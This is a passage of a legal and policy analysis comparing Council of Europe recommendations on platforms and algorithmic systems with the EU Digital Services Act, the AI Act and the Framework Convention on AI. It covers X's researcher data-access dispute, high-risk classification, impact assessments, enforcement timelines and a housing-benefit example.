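The Commission also found that X had rejected researchers for invalid reasons. Researchers seeking public data do not need an institutional affiliation or a base in the EU, as long as their work contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. A study comparing election interference in several countries can therefore qualify even if some of the data come from outside the EU. X was also not allowed to steer applicants towards paid access, which cost at least $5,000 a month for a comparable service.

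X's terms also prohibited scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages. The Commission held that this contradicted Article 40 and that eligible researchers do not need to ask permission first. Marsh and Seiling point out that a platform could still block these researchers until they show that they qualify. The finding brings EU practice close to the recommendation, which also protects researchers against terms of service but requires ethics approval.

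X challenged the fine before the EU's General Court in February 2026 (Agence Europe, *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*). In a statement published by ADF International, an advocacy group that supports the appeal, X complained of a superficial investigation and a "tortured interpretation" of the law. ADF International also sees a severe threat to free speech. That is hard to accept for the part of the decision on data access, since giving researchers access to public posts does not remove any of them.

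The decision has had some effect despite the dispute. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X agreed to give eligible researchers free access, speed up its screening and change its terms on scraping. The board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, partly because its audit provisions were weak. The Commission still accepted it in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, so it's too early to know whether access has improved.

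Researchers have also gone to court. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data without quotas, for research ahead of the Hungarian elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the order ran until 30 June. The ruling shows that a national court can be faster than the Commission, but EU case law has not yet settled whether private parties can generally enforce the DSA this way.

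### Values and risks

The DSA and the recommendation overlap. Helberger, Borchardt and Vaccari, the rapporteurs and chair of the committee that drafted the recommendation, distinguish the two by describing the DSA as risk-based and their own text as "value-based". They argue that the DSA concentrates on the damage platforms might do, whereas the recommendation also calls on governments to help technology serve democracy. They refer to Articles 26 and 31 of the DSA proposal, which became Articles 34 and 40 of the final law.

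The claim is strongest where the recommendation calls on governments to fund public service media and independent research, support the digital transformation of news organisations and limit concentrated power over public opinion. A platform could comply fully with the DSA even if local newspapers were closing and researchers had no money to study the consequences. The recommendation also contains a broader research exception, which would let platforms reuse data they had lawfully collected for other purposes.

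The contrast is less convincing for platforms themselves. The recommendation also includes human rights impact assessments, and it reserves substantial obligations for very large intermediaries and high-risk activities. Helberger and colleagues present its support for independent checks on platforms' data as an addition to the DSA's research access, but the DSA also requires independent audits. They were also describing their own work, before anyone had applied the DSA. Their argument that the two texts are complementary is reasonable, but it offers little evidence of whether one influenced the other.

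### Evidence of influence in either direction

The Commission included the DSA's main rules on risk and data access in its proposal of December 2020, six months before the Council of Europe's consultation draft, so those rules cannot have come from the recommendation. The consultation draft could have influenced later amendments, one of which opened non-public data to some civil society organisations as well as academics. But it is an unlikely source for that amendment, because it reserved individual-level data for university researchers.

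It is more plausible that the DSA proposal influenced the recommendation. The proposal had special duties for "very large online platforms". The 2021 draft of the recommendation recommended reserving substantial obligations for "very large companies" and high-risk ones, and the final text changed "very large companies" to "very large internet intermediaries". The new phrase looks more like the DSA's, but the Council of Europe was already using the term "internet intermediaries" in 2018. The final definition also refers to a service's ability to affect freedom of expression, while the DSA's threshold is a number of users. The final text also leaves out the draft's exemption for very small, low-risk intermediaries, which had made the draft more similar to the DSA.

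The rule on profiling is a better candidate for borrowing. The Commission's proposal required very large platforms to explain how users could modify the main "parameters" of their recommender systems and to offer at least one option "not based on profiling". The 2021 draft also called for users to be able to modify the parameters of profiling, and for versions of services "not based on profiling". The drafters may well have taken this combination from the Commission, although the recommendation cites only Council of Europe texts and both organisations already had rules on profiling.

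The proposal and the draft also set similar vetting conditions, with both requiring academic affiliation, expertise, independence from commercial interests and the ability to protect data. This similarity adds little to the case, because almost any cautious scheme for sharing sensitive data would include such conditions.

The 2022 disinformation code may draw on *Information Disorder*, a 2017 study for the Council of Europe by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan. The study distinguishes disinformation, which is false and created to cause harm, from misinformation, which is false but not intended to harm, and malinformation, which is genuine but used to cause harm. The code also separates disinformation from misinformation by intent, but it counts economic or political gain as a motive and has no category for malinformation. It is unconfirmed whether the code or its preparatory reports cite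 the study, and the shared terms are too common to establish influence without a citation.

Cole (2022), in *Council of Europe publishes recommendations on principles for media and communication governance*, thinks that the 2022 recommendation and two others adopted the same day could spread approaches similar to the DSA's beyond the EU. The Council of Europe has members outside the EU through which this could happen. But a government that followed the 2022 recommendation would still have to write its own law and give a regulator the power to enforce it. Until then, a researcher studying an election outside the EU could cite the recommendation to a platform but could not use it to compel access. Article 40 of the DSA would help only if the study also contributed to understanding risks inside the EU.

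## Algorithmic systems in the 2020 recommendation and the AI Act

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020) covers software that ranks posts on a platform and the often similar software that ranks job applicants or benefit claimants. Under paragraphs A.2 and A.14 of its guidelines, an algorithmic system need not learn from data, so a fixed formula that officials wrote to calculate pensions could count as one.

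The AI Act covers less than the 2020 recommendation. Article 3(1), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people, but it includes software that reasons from encoded knowledge, so a system can qualify without learning. An annex added in 2026 also lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among AI technologies.

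Software that applies simple rules can do serious damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, largely by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. The 2020 recommendation would cover such software, but the AI Act probably would not.

The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. The recommendation contains no such exemption, but the Council of Europe's Statute excludes national defence from the organisation's remit. In practice, the difference mainly concerns intelligence services.

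### What counts as high risk

Under paragraph A.11 of the recommendation, a use is high-risk if it can have serious consequences for individuals, or if the lack of an alternative makes a violation of people's rights particularly likely. The Act relies on lists in two annexes. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products in Annex I, such as lifts, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety check. A system is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and policing.

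A list gives companies more certainty but leaves gaps. Annex III does not include software that helps a private landlord choose tenants, unless it amounts to credit scoring. Under A.11 such software could easily count as high-risk, since a family may be left without a home. Annex III also omits the recommender systems of large platforms, which fall under the DSA's risk duties instead.

Some systems listed in Annex III are exempt from the high-risk rules because they only perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. However, this exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, according to *High risk AI systems*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

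### Impact assessments

The recommendation calls for mandatory human rights impact assessments of all high-risk systems (B.5.1). Public authorities should carry them out before buying a system, during its development and regularly while they use it. Independent experts should review the results, and the public should have access to them. Where appropriate, affected people should have "real decision-making power" in design, testing and review. Public authorities should not use a system if an assessment finds significant risks that they cannot mitigate (B.5.4).

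Article 27 of the Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from fewer organisations: public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to select staff does not need one. The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, whom it may harm, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The organisation sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces most of the Act, but does not need its approval. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database.

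*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises this duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The criticism is fair by the recommendation's standards, because Article 27 requires neither independent review nor consultation of the people affected.

The EU has since made the assessment easier. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations can reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and the Commission's AI Office must provide a questionnaire, including an automated tool. This will help small towns with few specialists, but officials might treat the questionnaire as the whole assessment.

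### Data, testing and prohibited systems

Both texts address biased data. Paragraph B.2.2 of the recommendation warns that data may act as a proxy for characteristics such as race, religion or political opinion. Article 10 of the Act requires providers (organisations that develop a system or have it developed under their own name) to examine their data for bias and ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Since 2026, organisations that use AI have also been allowed to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Under the recommendation, testing should likewise avoid real personal data where possible.

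The texts differ more on the purpose of testing. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to test whether it performs consistently for its intended purpose. Paragraph B.3.3 of the recommendation also calls for independent evaluation of whether that purpose is lawful and legitimate. A model that accurately predicts which claimants are least likely to appeal against a benefit cut might perform well in a technical test, but it should fail that evaluation.

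Article 5 of the AI Act bans, among other things, harmful manipulation, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools, with some exceptions. The 2020 recommendation has no list of banned practices. Under paragraph A.15, states should require that a system be refused if it creates a high risk of irreversible damage or is too opaque for people to control. This standard can cover technologies nobody foresaw, but a company can't know in advance what a government will refuse. The EU's bans are easier to enforce, but adding one requires amending the Act, as happened in 2026 with the bans on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material.

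### Contesting a decision

The recommendation's strongest protections are for people who want to challenge a decision. Under paragraph B.4.3, they should receive an explanation, an opportunity to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision. Nobody may ask them to waive the right to challenge, and using it should be affordable.

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, but not to a new decision. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's current text, covers decisions that rely on most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person can ask the organisation that made the decision what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Under Article 85, anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority takes the complaint into account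 in its supervision but does not decide individual claims, such as whether a claimant should get money back.

EU data protection law fills part of this gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. If a company justifies such a decision by a contract or by consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. If a national law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not apply when an official takes advice from software but genuinely makes the decision, but the recommendation does.

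### What the Act adds

The Act's main advantage over the recommendation is enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it is much weaker than the independent review in the recommendation. But market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards and order a system off the market. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through these authorities.

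Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For large companies, the limit is the higher figure. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, and the 3% fines do not cover the duty to carry out an impact assessment under Article 27. A city that skipped its assessment would face only whatever penalty national law provides.

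The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, before anyone builds them into a product. Providers must document their models, give information about them to developers who use them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The recommendation, written before chatbots of this kind were widely available, has no separate rules for these models.

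### Which duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start for most systems on 2 August 2026. Days before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them. The reason given in its recitals is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
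| Original bans | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | In force since 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| General-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency about chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content | In force since 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for marking the output of older generators |
| Complaints to market surveillance authorities | In force since 2 August 2026 |
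| Bans on systems for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including Article 27 assessments | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

A right to complain is of little use without an authority to receive complaints. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that enforcement cannot begin until member states set up their market surveillance authorities.

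The omnibus did not expressly postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. But that right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules for Annex III do not apply until December 2027. People probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then, although the GDPR may already entitle them to an explanation of a fully automated decision.

### A housing benefit decided by software

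Suppose a city buys a model trained on past cases to predict which households still qualify for a housing benefit, and stops payments to the others.

Under the recommendation, this use is high-risk because a public authority makes the decision, claimants can't opt out, and some may lose their homes. The city should assess the effects on human rights before buying the model and compare its results with those of other methods. It should check, for example, whether a claimant's postcode acts as a proxy for ethnic origin. A household that loses its benefit should know that software was involved and be able to get a hearing and a new decision by a person.

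The use is also on the Act's high-risk list. The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains that point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI that determines whether authorities grant, reduce or revoke benefits, but not software that merely assigns each application to an official. The vendor must manage risks, check the data and complete the conformity assessment. The city must carry out the Article 27 assessment, assign competent staff to oversee the model, tell claimants about it and explain decisions on request. If the city developed the model itself, it would have the vendor's duties as well.

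These high-risk duties will start on 2 December 2027, or as late as 2 August 2030 if the vendor first supplied the same model before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design. For now, the city must support its staff's AI literacy and avoid the banned practices, including social scoring, which could cover cutting off a family because of unrelated social behaviour.

If officials instead write the rules themselves and the software stops payment whenever recorded income exceeds a threshold, almost nothing changes under the recommendation. There are no training data to check, but the income records may still be wrong, and the family needs the same hearing. Under the AI Act, the software is probably not an AI system, so the city has none of these duties, even after 2027. A more elaborate expert system could still qualify as one, but the Act's data rules would then apply only to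 the data used to test it.

The city could therefore avoid the Act by choosing simpler software. Officials can usually explain a fixed rule more easily than a learned model, so this is not always a bad result. But if the family's income record is wrong, an explanation will not correct it, and the family would have to rely on the GDPR, national administrative law and the Convention.

### Whether the recommendation shaped the AI Act

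The recommendation came early enough to influence the AI Act. The Council of Europe has published a first draft dated 12 November 2018, more than two years before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft already included impact assessments, the possibility of refusing a system, and a right to have decisions "reconsidered, remade, and justified" without relying on algorithms. It is unconfirmed whether the Act's preparatory documents cite the recommendation.

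The recommendation and the AI Act match most closely on impact assessments. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) describes Article 27 as something the European Parliament won against a Commission proposal that had protected fundamental rights inadequately. Parliament's June 2023 position was closer to the recommendation than the final law is. It would have required most organisations using high-risk AI to involve affected groups as far as possible, and not to use a system if they could not find a way to mitigate its risks. The negotiators dropped both requirements.

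But Parliament had other models for the assessment. Mantelero traces it to established human rights practice and to experience with data protection assessments. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011 already called on companies to assess their effects on human rights, consult affected groups and act on the findings. The GDPR requires an assessment where processing is likely to create a "high risk" to people's rights, and the organisation must consult a regulator if it can't reduce that risk. The recommendation cites the UN principles and the Council of Europe's data protection convention, so both sides could have reached similar rules from the same material.

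Much of the overlap between the two texts on explanations and human review also comes from data protection law. Recital 27 of the Act refers to human oversight and several other principles from the 2019 ethics guidelines of an expert group appointed by the Commission.

The Act omits the recommendation's most distinctive ideas, including the review of a system's purpose and the broad right to a non-automated decision. The recommendation's 2018 draft had a "right to obfuscation", which would have let people deliberately supply misleading information to interfere with surveillance. The final recommendation kept a softer version, and the Act has nothing similar. Some members of Parliament may have drawn on the recommendation, but its influence on the adopted Act was probably small.

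### The Framework Convention on AI

The recommendation is more clearly connected to the Council of Europe's own AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Work on the treaty began in a separate committee, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose feasibility study of December 2020 drew on the recommendation's definition of algorithmic systems. A successor committee then negotiated the treaty, with the Commission representing the EU.

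The treaty uses a narrower definition, which covers only systems that infer how to generate outputs and is worded almost identically to the one in the AI Act. Both follow a definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so the similarity is weak evidence that either text influenced the other.

Unlike the recommendation, the treaty binds the states that ratify it. They must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their laws must provide for risk and impact assessments and for effective remedies. For other private companies, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take other suitable measures. National defence is outside the treaty, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The parties report to a conference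 of their representatives, which has no power to impose fines.

The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU signed it that day. The EU will be bound only if the European Parliament consents and the member governments decide that the EU should join. The treaty cannot take effect until three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

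When the EU signed, it decided to implement the treaty only through the AI Act and other existing EU law. If the EU joined the treaty, the family in the housing example would therefore gain few new rights it could use directly. If the city's software used hand-written rules, the treaty would probably not apply to it.
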